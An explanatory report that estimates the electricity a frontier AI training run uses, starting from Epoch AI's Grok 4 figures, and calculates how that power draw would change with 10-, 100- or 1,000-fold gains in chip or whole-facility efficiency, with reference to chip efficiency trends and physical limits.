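# How Much Power a Frontier AI Training Run Would Need if Hardware Became 10, 100 or 1,000 Times More Efficient

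## Compute, energy and power in a present-day training run

Training is the long calculation that produces an AI model. Computers feed the model text, images or other data, compare its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjust its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, to make its next predictions slightly better. For a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable of its time, companies run this calculation for weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. The chips, the servers that hold them and the cooling equipment all use electricity. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, and the nonprofit Epoch AI, estimates that a single frontier run draws roughly 100 to 150 megawatts.

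A load of that size is hard to hide, so power use interests people who want to observe AI development from outside, for instance to check that a company or country keeps to an agreed limit. Even if an operator keeps a model's design secret and puts the chips in a plain building, the electricity has to come in over power lines or from on-site generators, and the heat has to go out through large cooling units. Colossus, the data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI trained its Grok 3 and Grok 4 models, drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand, according to EPRI. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute estimates the power of such sites from commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures.

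Power also works as a measure for any type of chip. A count of chips means little without knowing their type, whereas a megawatt is the same whether the chips are Nvidia's, Google's or a design that nobody outside the company has seen. Converting megawatts back to computing is less reliable, because the result depends on how much electricity each operation uses. If hardware did the same work for a tenth, a hundredth or a thousandth of the energy, the same training run would draw much less power. How much less, and whether anyone would still notice the load, depends on how much power training runs use today.

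### What the units measure

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a decimal point, such as 1.5 × 2.25. Chips often multiply two numbers and add a third in one go, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, counts that as two FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, or 21 followed by 24 zeros.

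If researchers know a model's size and the amount of training data, they can estimate the training compute by counting operations. Passing one token (a word or a piece of a word) through a language model takes about two FLOP per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and its training used an estimated 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which implies about 16 trillion tokens.

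If a developer keeps a model's size and training data secret, researchers estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chip's top speed and the utilization, which is the fraction of top speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI gives the example of an OpenAI image model that took 2,500 days on a V100, an older Nvidia chip with a top speed of 1.25×10^14 FLOP per second. At an assumed utilization of 30%, that makes 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30–50%, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The estimates for xAI's models use this method, so they also depend on guesses about factors such as utilization.

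Some FLOPs also use less energy than others. A chip can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can cut the electricity per FLOP, in theory by half, without buying new chips. Epoch does not adjust its totals for precision.

A joule is a unit of energy, about what it takes to lift a small apple by one metre. Power is the rate at which energy is used, and it is measured in watts, where one watt is one joule per second. Nvidia's H100, the chip behind most of the training compute in Epoch's database, draws at most 700 watts. A watt-hour is the energy used by drawing one watt for one hour, or 3,600 joules, so an H100 at full load uses 700 watt-hours in an hour. Data centres need bigger units, the megawatt (MW, a million watts) for power and the gigawatt-hour (GWh, a billion watt-hours)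 for energy. An average wind turbine produces about 10 GWh in a year.

Energy per operation is the electricity used divided by the FLOP performed, measured in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. By its specifications, an H100 uses about 0.7 pJ per FLOP, since it draws 700 joules per second and performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A real facility full of H100s uses about three times as much per FLOP, because the chips run well below top speed and the equipment around them also draws power. A figure in picojoules is therefore ambiguous unless it is labeled as covering the chip or the whole facility.

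Power usage effectiveness (PUE) covers part of that surrounding draw. It is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. If the servers and network switches take 100 MW and the site takes 120 MW, the PUE is 1.2, and the extra 20 MW goes to cooling, lighting and losses in transformers. Epoch AI's *Estimation* notes for its database of computing clusters cite a 2024 national report on data-centre energy use for average PUEs of 1.14 at specialised AI facilities in 2023 and 1.43 across all American data centres.

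Peak power is the most a site draws, with all its equipment at the limit. Average power is the energy used divided by the time. A site with a peak of 100 MW that uses 1,800 MWh in a day averages 75 MW. The difference matters when comparing published figures, because many are peaks but are not labelled as such.

### The reference run

Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, is a good example because Epoch AI still listed it in September 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 chip running for one hour) and multiplies this by four factors to calculate the electricity used.

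| Step | Calculation | Running total (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at their maximum rated power | 246 million hours × 700 W | 172 GWh |
| Other computing equipment, such as processors and switches | × 2.03 | 350 GWh |
| Cooling and conversion losses (PUE) | × 1.2 | 420 GWh |
| Average draw as a share of peak | × 0.75 | 315 GWh |

Epoch publishes the result as 310 GWh, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding in the inputs. About 31 of the wind turbines mentioned above would generate that much energy in a year. Dividing 310 GWh, or 1.1×10^15 J, by 5×10^26 FLOP gives about 2.2 pJ per FLOP for the whole facility.

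The average power a training run needs depends on its energy use and how long it lasts. Over 100 days (2,400 hours), 310 GWh averages about 130 MW. Completing 246 million H100-hours in that time requires about 103,000 H100s. At full load, each accounts for 1.7 kW of facility power (700 W × 2.03 × 1.2), so the peak is about 175 MW.

The reference run uses 5×10^26 FLOP and 310 GWh over 100 days, drawing about 130 MW on average and 175 MW at peak. The energy figure is Epoch's estimate, the 100-day duration is a convention, and the two power figures are calculated.

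Some of the four factors are more certain than others. The 700 W is a manufacturer's rating, but the allowance for other equipment is an estimate that varies. In its model database, Epoch AI uses 1.82 instead of 2.03. It gets 1.82 by dividing the 10.2 kW rating of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server by the 5.6 kW rating of the server's chips. For Nvidia's newer GB200 systems, Epoch AI splits the overheads differently but gets a facility peak of 2.44 times chip power, which is also the product of 2.03 and 1.2. This agreement supports the total more than it supports any single factor.

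PUE has the widest range in Epoch's own work. Epoch uses 1.08 for models of 2025, following Google's disclosures, and 1.4 for new AI sites at maximum load. Raising PUE from 1.08 to 1.4 increases the reference run's average power from about 115 MW to about 150 MW. That difference matters for sizing a substation, but it is small next to the tenfold to thousandfold changes considered here.

### Run length

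Power is energy divided by time, so the same training run could draw as much power as a steelworks or only as much as a modest factory, depending on how long it takes. The table keeps the energy and chip-hours of the reference run fixed and changes only the duration. All its figures are calculated from these values.

| Duration | H100s needed | Average power | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 340,000 | 430 MW | 580 MW |
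| 90 days | 114,000 | 145 MW | 195 MW |
| 100 days | 103,000 | 130 MW | 175 MW |
| 120 days | 85,000 | 110 MW | 145 MW |
| 180 days | 57,000 | 72 MW | 97 MW |
| 365 days | 28,000 | 35 MW | 48 MW |

A hundred days is a typical length for a large training run. EPRI reports 90 to 100 days for GPT-4, 90 for Llama 3.1-405B and perhaps 120 for Grok 3. The longest disclosed run among recent large models lasted 180 days and trained Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

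Training Grok 4 may not have taken 100 days. Colossus grew from 100,000 to 200,000 chips during 2025, and EPRI considers it unclear how many were online when xAI trained the model. If all 200,000 had been H100s working on Grok 4 throughout, the run would have lasted about 51 days and drawn about 250 MW on average.

A developer could reduce the power load by training more slowly. Even without better hardware, stretching the run from 100 days to a year cuts the power by a factor of 3.7 and needs only about a quarter of the chips. But chips and training methods improve so quickly that a rival who starts later, with better ones, can finish first. Epoch AI estimates that runs are probably not worth extending beyond about 8.6 months, with a range of roughly 6 to 14 months. At 8.6 months, the reference run would average just under 50 MW.

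That limit assumes a commercial race, though. A government that cared more about secrecy than about being first would have less reason to keep to it, so the 35 MW in the bottom row is realistic for such a developer.

### Checks against other runs

Epoch AI also publishes a table of the power that individual training runs drew, which offers a rough check on the reference run. It lists Grok 3 at about 110 MW, Llama 3.1-405B at 22 MW and GPT-4 at 19 MW. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, a dashboard that follows the same database, describes these numbers as average draw. But Epoch's documentation says it multiplies the number of chips by their maximum rated power and then by the overheads, which gives peak draw. Grok 3's 110 MW is therefore comparable to the reference run's peak of 175 MW, not its average of 130 MW.

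The gap between 110 and 175 MW has two causes. By Epoch's formula, 110 MW corresponds to about 80,000 H100s, while the reference run uses 103,000. The formula also assumes lower overheads, and would put the reference run at about 140 MW. EPRI gives a peak of around 150 MW for Colossus when it held about 100,000 H100s. The reference run's 175 MW is therefore a little higher than these two estimates for a cluster of about the same size.

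Energy per operation can be tested the same way, by combining Epoch's peak power with EPRI's durations and assuming that average draw is three quarters of peak. For Grok 3, this gives 1.9 or 2.4 pJ per FLOP, depending on which of two Epoch estimates of its training compute is used. The reference run's 2.2 pJ falls between them. This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because the same company trained both models in the same building and the estimates for both rest on largely the same assumptions.

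Llama 3.1-405B, which was also trained on H100s, gives a more independent estimate because Meta published a good deal about it. That estimate is about 3.4 pJ per FLOP. At that rate, the reference run would need about 470 GWh and draw an average of about 195 MW. For GPT-4, which was trained on an older generation of chips, the estimate is about 5.6 pJ per FLOP.

### How much of this is guesswork

The chip-hours are the least certain input. Epoch AI estimated them from what it knew about Grok 3's training and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up for Grok 4, and it warns that xAI's public statements are "often vague".

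The estimate also implies high chip utilization. Dividing 5×10^26 FLOP by 246 million H100-hours gives about 5.6×10^14 FLOP per second per chip. This is some 57% of an H100's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, above Epoch's typical range of 30–50%. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or done part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or either the FLOP or the chip-hour figure may be wrong. At 40% utilization, the same FLOP would take about 350 million H100-hours and 440 GWh, for an average of 185 MW, which is close to what Llama's figures imply. If the reference run's energy figure is wrong, it is therefore more likely to be too low.

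Compute estimates are uncertain even for a comparatively well-documented model such as Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 3.5×10^26 FLOP in the power table and 4.6×10^26 in a list of the largest models. Epoch grades its compute estimates by confidence, and the best grade means only a 90% chance of being within a factor of three. A threefold error in either direction would put the reference run anywhere from about 43 MW to about 390 MW. For models whose developers disclose almost nothing, Epoch sometimes infers compute from test scores. When its researchers tested this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

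It is also unclear what a model's compute total should include. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts only the final training run and leaves out earlier experiments. It also raises the unsettled question of whether, when a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger. The article's main finding is that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, so a newer and better model does not necessarily need more power to train.

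Power measured from outside a site will include more than one run, so it may be a good deal higher than the 130 MW that the reference run needs. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research computing at three AI companies, among them the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments and other development work, some of it probably on the same machines. A site also keeps drawing power after a run ends. EPRI points out that the chips cost too much to leave idle, so operators move them to other tasks.

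### Is Grok 4 still the largest?

Grok 4's training run is the largest publicly known, but quite possibly not the largest so far. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which asked forecasters about the chance of a run of 10^27 FLOP before June 2027, treated Grok 4 as the record. A year later no public estimate had surpassed it. However, no leading laboratory has published the training compute of its 2026 models, and the latest entries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* cover other topics, such as chip shipments and test scores.

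The scale of the data centers suggests that larger runs are under way. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, stated in its share prospectus in May 2026 that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, also in Memphis (quoted in Willison 2026). Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page estimates that by August the site hosted about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and its computing equipment drew 946 MW. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chips provide it. With overheads, supplying that capacity takes between roughly 1 kW on the newest chips and 1.7 kW on the H100 itself. If the whole site were used for one run, as efficiently as Epoch assumes for Grok 4, it could repeat the reference run in about nine days. However, Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor also use the site, and SpaceX has given no compute figure for Grok 5.

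Estimates of what a mid-2026 frontier model might require are only informed guesses. One outside commentator who follows chip deployments closely puts the largest models of 2026 at about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, 2.6 times the reference run. At the same 2.2 pJ per FLOP, that would take some 800 GWh, or about 340 MW on average over 100 days. The commentator assumes 200,000 H100s or a comparable number of Amazon's chips, with about 300 MW of computing equipment running for three months, mostly on less demanding 8-bit arithmetic. With the reference run's allowances for cooling and average load, that hardware would draw about 270 MW.

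## Power draw at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the efficiency

At today's 2.2 pJ per FLOP for the whole facility, the reference run needs 310 GWh, an average of 130 MW over 100 days. At 0.22 pJ, it would need 31 GWh and average 13 MW over the same period. The efficiency multiplier, N, is the factor by which energy per operation falls. If it applies equally to everything on the site, from the chips to the chillers, it is a whole-facility multiplier, and power falls to 1/N. The table applies this multiplier to the reference run and to the outside estimate for a leading 2026 model, a run of about 1.3×10^27 FLOP. The figures in each row after the first are the first row's figures divided by N.

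| Efficiency multiplier | Energy, reference run | Average power | Peak power | Average power, larger run | Rough match for the reference run's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 310 GWh | 130 MW | 175 MW | 340 MW | 150 average US hospitals |
| 10 | 31 GWh | 13 MW | 17.5 MW | 34 MW | 15 average US hospitals |
| 100 | 3.1 GWh | 1.3 MW | 1.75 MW | 3.4 MW | One enclosed shopping mall |
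| 1,000 | 0.31 GWh | 130 kW | 175 kW | 340 kW | One mid-sized supermarket |

Any error in the starting estimate carries through to every row of the table. If the compute estimate for Grok 4 is off by a factor of three, the power draw in the hundredfold row could be anywhere from about 0.4 MW to 4 MW. Even an error of that size is smaller than the tenfold difference between rows.

The bottom rows are probably a little low for another reason. The reference run has a PUE of 1.2, which suits a large, purpose-built site. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates an average of 1.145 for American facilities that serve AI equipment and 1.45 for all American data centres in 2024. A cluster small enough to fit in an ordinary building might do no better than the national average, which would raise the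 130 kW to about 157 kW.

### Familiar loads of the same size

At today's efficiency, the reference run would draw roughly 2% of New Zealand's peak demand, which Epoch AI puts at about 7 GW. The larger run would draw nearly 5%.

The smaller loads are easier to compare with buildings. According to *Table C13. Total electricity consumption and expenditures, 2018* (2022) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), hospitals and other inpatient buildings used 65 billion kWh in 2018 and had 2.26 billion square feet of floor space. EIA's *Health Care* gives an average of 264,800 square feet per hospital, which implies about 8,500 hospitals. Each therefore used about 7.6 million kWh, an average draw of 0.87 MW. Hospitals stand in for factories in the table because EIA's survey covers only commercial buildings.

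Hospitals vary a lot in size, though. In 2007 the United States had about 3,040 hospitals larger than 200,000 square feet, with an average size of 640,000, according to EIA's *Large hospitals tend to be energy-intensive* (2012). HFM Magazine's *Feds release hospital energy data* (2012) gives their combined electricity use as 194 trillion British thermal units, which averages about 2.1 MW per hospital. A run drawing 1.3 MW therefore falls between an average hospital and a large one. The closest match is an enclosed shopping mall, which uses an average of 10.1 million kWh a year, or about 1.2 MW, according to EIA's *Table PBA4. Electricity consumption totals and conditional intensities by building activity subcategories* (2016). An average wind turbine produces nearly as much over a year.

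A load of 130 kW is comparable to that of several building types in the same 2012 figures. The average grocery store used 753,000 kWh a year (86 kW), the average laboratory building 1.2 million kWh (140 kW) and the average hotel 1.4 million kWh (160 kW). EIA's *Food Sales* gives 53.3 kWh per square foot for food stores in 2018, so 130 kW corresponds to a store of about 21,000 square feet and the larger run's 340 kW to one of about 56,000. That average includes convenience stores, which use more electricity per square foot than supermarkets, so a supermarket with the same load would be somewhat bigger.

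There are also far more buildings at the lower levels. In the 2018 survey, about 22,000 commercial buildings used more than 5 million kWh a year, averaging about 1.3 MW each. Another 188,000 used between 1 and 5 million kWh, a range that includes average draws of 130 kW and 340 kW. A 13 MW load is about ten times the average for the top category.

### Ten times more efficient at what?

These figures hold only if the multiplier applies to everything on the site. "Ten times more efficient" usually describes a chip, and the AI chips use only about 41% of the reference run's electricity. A chip-only multiplier leaves the efficiency of the other computing equipment unchanged.

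Its effect is easy to work out. Call the chips' power C. For every watt of chip power, the other computing equipment (ordinary processors, memory, storage, network switches) draws r watts, so the computing equipment as a whole draws C × (1 + r). Cooling and conversion losses multiply that by the PUE. When only the chips improve, their power falls to C/N, but the other equipment goes on drawing C × r. Dividing the new total by the old one cancels the PUE, and also the allowance for average load:

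power = starting power × (1/N + r) / (1 + r)

In Epoch AI's Grok 4 calculation, the computing equipment draws 2.03 times as much power as the chips alone, so r is 1.03. The table breaks down the reference run's average power.

| Average power (MW) | Today | Chips 10× better | Chips 100× better | Chips 1,000× better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 53 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Other computing equipment | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
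| Cooling and conversion losses | 22 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 130 | 72 | 67 | 66 |

A tenfold efficiency gain cuts chip power by 48 MW and saves another 10 MW of cooling because the chips give off less heat. The chips then draw only about 5 MW, so a further hundredfold improvement saves about 6 MW, including cooling. Even if the chips used no electricity, the total would not fall below r/(1 + r) of the starting power, or about half.

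Epoch's figures for newer hardware give a slightly lower floor. Epoch AI breaks down the power of a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which succeeded the H100 generation, at peak load:

| Where the power goes | Watts per watt of chip power |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.00 |
| Rest of the server (processors, interconnect, storage) | 0.53 |
| Other computing equipment (switches between servers, management machines) | 0.21 |
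| Cooling, lighting and power losses | 0.70 |
| Whole facility | 2.44 |

The middle two rows give an r of about 0.74 (1.53 × 1.14, minus 1). At that value, the reference run draws 63 MW at ten times the chip efficiency and 56 MW at both 100 and 1,000 times. Most of these factors come from Nvidia's specifications and model designs, so real sites may differ. The cooling allowance averages two outside estimates of peak PUE, 1.44 and 1.35. Epoch warns that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. This difference barely affects the floor, because the PUE cancels out of the formula.

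Beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency, power draw depends more on r than on N. Raising the gain from 10 to 1,000 times saves 6 or 7 MW, while the difference between the two values of r changes the draw by 9 or 10 MW.

The limit is clearer in the larger run. With chips 1,000 times more efficient, its power draw would fall from 340 MW to between 145 and 173 MW, which is more than the reference run draws today.

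### How much the other equipment really draws

Servers draw less power in practice than they are rated for. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements on an eight-chip H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory with benchmark data from a cloud company. Nvidia rates the server at 10.2 kW. It drew 8.4 kW with its AI chips and ordinary processors both at full load, and averaged 7.8 kW while training a version of Meta's Llama model. That average is 76% of the rating, close to the three quarters that Epoch assumes for the reference run.

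Eight H100s at full power draw 5.6 kW of the 8.4 kW, leaving 2.8 kW for the rest of the server, or 0.5 W per watt of chip power. The ratings would give 0.82 W. Adding Epoch's 14% for equipment outside the servers gives an r of about 0.71, so the measurements support the GB200 value of 0.74 more than the 1.03 in the Grok 4 calculation. This check is rough because the stress test covered a single server, while a frontier run links tens of thousands of chips. Newkirk and colleagues give the same caveat about their data.

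Server design also changes the ratio. The Brookhaven machine has two ordinary processors for every eight H100s. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) describes servers with two for every four, and puts the four chips at 2,800 W and the two processors at 720 W at full load. The processors alone therefore add 0.26 W per watt of chip power, twice what the same pair would add if it served eight chips.

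But treating r as completely fixed is too pessimistic. An H100 server of this kind contains 12 fan modules, which have less to do when the chips give off less heat. As a first approximation, Newkirk and colleagues treat fan power as proportional to the power of the other components. Losses in the server's power supplies should shrink too, since less current passes through them. Memory and the links between chips are harder to predict. Their power may depend on how many operations the chips perform, how much data moves, or both.

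None of these studies metered each component separately, so the share of the other equipment's power that would shrink is a guess. If half of it fell in proportion to the chips' power and half stayed constant, then with r at 0.74 the reference run would draw about 38 MW at ten times the chip efficiency, 29 MW at 100 times and 28 MW at 1,000 times.

Idle servers give a rough lower bound. The Brookhaven server drew 1.8 kW when idle, and the reference run needs about 12,900 such servers. Together they would draw 23 MW idle, or about 28 MW with cooling and losses. Some of that goes to the AI chips. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* reports 72.5 W for an idle H100, a tenth of its maximum. Without the chips' share, the site would still draw about 19 MW, not counting network switches. A server feeding data to working chips uses more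 power than an idle one, so this equipment would draw more than 19 MW during training.

Operators' settings could raise that minimum. Smith and colleagues assume that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power, and a hardware architect at a large semiconductor manufacturer supported that figure. Other industry experts suggested it could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. At 50%, the 12,900 servers would draw 79 MW while idle, including cooling. But these experts were mainly describing data centres that answer users' queries. Training is less sensitive to short delays, and an operator who wanted a small load would have good reason to turn on the power-saving settings.

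If servers stay as they are today, better chips alone would probably cut the reference run's power draw to between 20 and 70 MW. That is a large saving, but still smaller than the one in the tenfold row of the first table.

### What it takes to reach the lower rows

Getting further requires the other equipment to improve as well. If it becomes M times more efficient while the chips become N times more efficient, the formula turns into:

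power = starting power × (1/N + r/M) / (1 + r)

Setting M to 1 gives the chip-only case, and setting M equal to N gives the whole-facility case. The formula can also be used to calculate how much the other equipment must improve to reach a target load. The whole table assumes chips that are 1,000 times more efficient.

| Target for average power | Improvement needed in other equipment, r = 0.74 | Improvement needed in other equipment, r = 1.03 |
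|---|---|---|
| 13 MW | 4.3× | 5.1× |
| 1.3 MW | 45× | 53× |
| 130 kW | 1,000× | 1,000× |

A fivefold improvement in processors, memory and networking, which seems modest next to a thousandfold improvement in chips, would bring the run down to about 13 MW. Reaching 1.3 MW would require this equipment, which today's buyers treat as secondary, to improve about fiftyfold.

Better cooling could not match even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency. Perfect cooling and lossless power conversion would only cut the reference run from 130 MW to about 108 MW, because PUE cannot fall below 1. Smith and colleagues expect average PUE at American facilities serving AI equipment to fall only from 1.145 in 2024 to 1.136 in 2030.

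### Which multiplier fits which gain

Two chips that are both 1,000 times more efficient can leave a data centre using very different amounts of electricity. Suppose one draws the same 700 W as an H100 but does 1,000 times as much work. The reference run then needs 103 chips instead of 103,000, and those 103 fit in 13 eight-chip servers. Nearly all the supporting processors, switches, fans and cables are eliminated too, so the whole-facility multiplier is a good approximation and the run draws about 130 kW.

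Now suppose the other chip is only as fast as an H100 but draws 0.7 W. The run still needs 103,000 chips to finish in 100 days. If the servers are of the same kind, it also still needs all 12,900 of them, with their processors, memory and network cards. The chip-only multiplier applies, and the run draws at least 56 MW. The manufacturer could redesign the server to hold many more of these low-power chips, and would have good reason to, but part of the saving would then come from the new server.

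With very fast chips, those 13 servers would have to supply data to each chip about 1,000 times as fast as today's servers do. If memory and network links can't keep up, the chips sit idle and the run takes longer. If engineers add more links and memory, overhead power per chip rises. The whole-facility multiplier therefore holds only if data movement becomes more energy-efficient at roughly the same pace as arithmetic.

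Over ordinary chip generations so far, the power drawn by the rest of the server has fallen roughly in step with chip efficiency. By the ratings Epoch uses, an H100 server draws 1.82 times as much power as its chips, while a GB200 server draws 1.53 times as much. Per H100-equivalent, the whole facility's power has fallen from about 1.7 kW to roughly 1 kW on the newest chips. Because that gain is less than a factor of two, it is weak evidence about what would happen with a factor of 100.

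Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic also saves energy across most of the facility, because the chips have half as many bits to fetch from memory and exchange with each other. If the same machines finish the run in half the time, or half as many machines finish it on schedule, processors and cooling use less energy too. Some of the work usually has to stay at higher precision, so a twofold saving is the best case.

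A longer run also reduces the power draw of every component. Stretching the reference run to a year, on chips that are 100 times more efficient in otherwise unchanged servers, would lower the load to about 15 to 18 MW. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore get close to the tenfold row of the first table by improving only the chips.

### Gains quoted for a single arithmetic step

Some efficiency claims cover less than a whole chip, such as the energy of one multiplication inside a circuit. A chip also uses energy to fetch numbers from memory, move them across its surface, store the results and exchange them with other chips. The H100's 700 W covers all of that, including 80 GB of memory in the same package. An efficiency gain for one arithmetic step applies only to the energy used in that step.

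The correction resembles the one for the facility. If the improved step takes a share a of the chip's power and everything else on the chip stays the same, the whole chip improves by:

chip multiplier = 1 / (a/N + 1 − a)

The table shows the reference run's power draw at each level of efficiency, with r at 0.74. The shares are illustrative, since the actual share depends on the chip and the model it is training.

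| Share of chip power in the improved step | Whole-chip gain, step 10× better | Average power | Whole-chip gain, step 1,000× better | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3× | 70 MW | 9.9× | 63 MW |
| 50% | 1.8× | 96 MW | 2.0× | 93 MW |
| 20% | 1.2× | 117 MW | 1.2× | 115 MW |

If arithmetic takes half of the chip's power, making it 1,000 times more efficient only halves what the chip uses, and the site still draws 93 MW. The remaining power goes to the parts of the chip that the efficiency claim doesn't cover.

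A server can use a lot of electricity while doing little arithmetic. In one case that Newkirk and colleagues examined, a Brookhaven server trained an image-recognition model twice, once in batches of 512 images and once in batches of 4,096. With the small batches, the AI chips were busy only 36% of the time, against 77–93% in the other Brookhaven runs, probably because they kept waiting for data from memory. Yet the server averaged 4.6 kW, about 59% of what it drew when training the Llama model. The small-batch run took 26.8 hours and used 123 kWh, while the large-batch run took 5.25 hours and used 30 kWh. The researchers left the small-batch run out of their final model because it behaved so differently from well-tuned training. But if arithmetic took almost no time or energy, chips would normally be waiting for data.

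Language models have a milder form of the same problem. During training, every server's power draw drops at regular intervals while the chips synchronise their results or load new data. Faster arithmetic shortens the busy periods between these pauses but not the pauses, so they take up a larger share of the run.

Mismatched baselines can inflate a claim further. Suppose a laboratory measures 0.07 pJ for one operation on a new circuit. The gain is tenfold against the H100's 0.7 pJ, the fair comparison for a complete chip, but about 31-fold against the reference run's 2.2 pJ, which covers the whole facility. If the new chip achieved 0.07 pJ with its memory and data movement included, and went into otherwise unchanged servers, the site's power would fall by about half.

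## How soon such gains could come and how fast training grows meanwhile

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) puts the improvement in chips' energy efficiency at 40% a year, or a doubling every two years. At that pace, a chip that does the H100's arithmetic for a tenth of the energy would take about seven years to arrive. The compute used in the largest training runs has meanwhile grown roughly fivefold a year, so frontier developers have used every efficiency gain to train bigger models, and their power draw has still risen. Power falls only for a developer who stops at a given level of capability, and better algorithms would probably save that developer more power than better chips.

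### The pace of chip efficiency

Epoch compares the chips in one number format, 16-bit, so a switch to shorter numbers doesn't count as progress. Its sample is nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, and EPRI gives a confidence interval of 30% to 60% a year. EPRI also cites a 2023 study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, which covered 47 graphics processors from 2010 to 2023 and found 26% a year, with a range of 23% to 29%. EPRI considers the larger sample statistically more reliable but perhaps less typical of the chips leading developers buy.

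Over a decade or two, the choice of rate makes a big difference. The waiting times below are arithmetic.

| Gain per year | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (larger sample) | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| 40% (leading AI chips) | 7 years | 14 years | 21 years |
| 60% (top of the range for leading chips) | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |

Recent chips have improved at different rates, so they don't show which row is right. Nvidia's B200 does 62% more computing per joule than the H100, which came out about two years earlier, a gain of 27% per year. Google's sixth-generation chip does 67% more per joule than its predecessor, which came out little more than a year earlier.

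The reference run assumes H100s, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2022. If efficiency improves 40% a year from then, the tenfold gain arrives around 2029 or 2030, the hundredfold gain around 2036 and the thousandfold gain around 2043. The B200 is already behind that schedule, since two years of 40% gains would have made it 96% more efficient than the H100.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The power of its computing equipment has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Capacity therefore grows about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, which implies that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. This separate, rough estimate agrees with the chip trend. It covers processors, memory and switches as well as AI chips, so the rest of the equipment has kept pace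 so far. Because both doubling times are rounded to whole months, the yearly improvement could be anywhere from 1.26-fold to 1.63-fold.

Shorter number formats have also improved efficiency. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes a 12-fold efficiency improvement over ten years to hardware and another eightfold to lower precision. Together that is nearly a hundredfold, but the gains from lower precision can't continue for long because developers will run out of bits to remove. EPRI allows for one more step, from 16-bit to 8-bit training, within five years. If that step doubled efficiency, which EPRI doubts, it would raise EPRI's baseline for efficiency growth from 33% to 52% a year.

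### How much room silicon has left

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of computing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, or resetting it regardless of its value, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 3×10^-21 joules. An H100 uses 0.7 pJ per FLOP, about 240 million times as much. Ordinary chips can't close most of that gap, because each FLOP involves many bits and a working circuit can't run at the minimum.

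In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how much of the gap engineers could close. CMOS is the type of silicon circuit in nearly all of today's processors. They added up two uses of energy in a single operation on an ideal chip working with 4-bit numbers.

Part of the energy goes to switching transistors. A transistor that holds its state reliably needs more than Landauer's minimum, and the researchers allowed between 3×10^-20 and 10^-18 joules per switch. They estimated 30 to 3,000 switches per operation. The low figure is based on a compact 4-bit multiplier of about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any time. The high figure includes the circuits that control the calculation.

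The other cost is charging the wires that carry signals between transistors:

energy = capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire holds at a given voltage. For on-chip wires it has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre since at least 2007, so most of the energy saving has to come from shorter wires and lower voltage. Chips run at about 0.7 volts today, and the researchers regarded 0.1 volts as the lowest practical value. Because wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut it 49-fold with no other change.

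Ho and colleagues then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges to get a spread of possible limits. The central estimate is 4.7×10^15 four-bit operations per joule. They assumed that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9×10^14 sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4×10^12.

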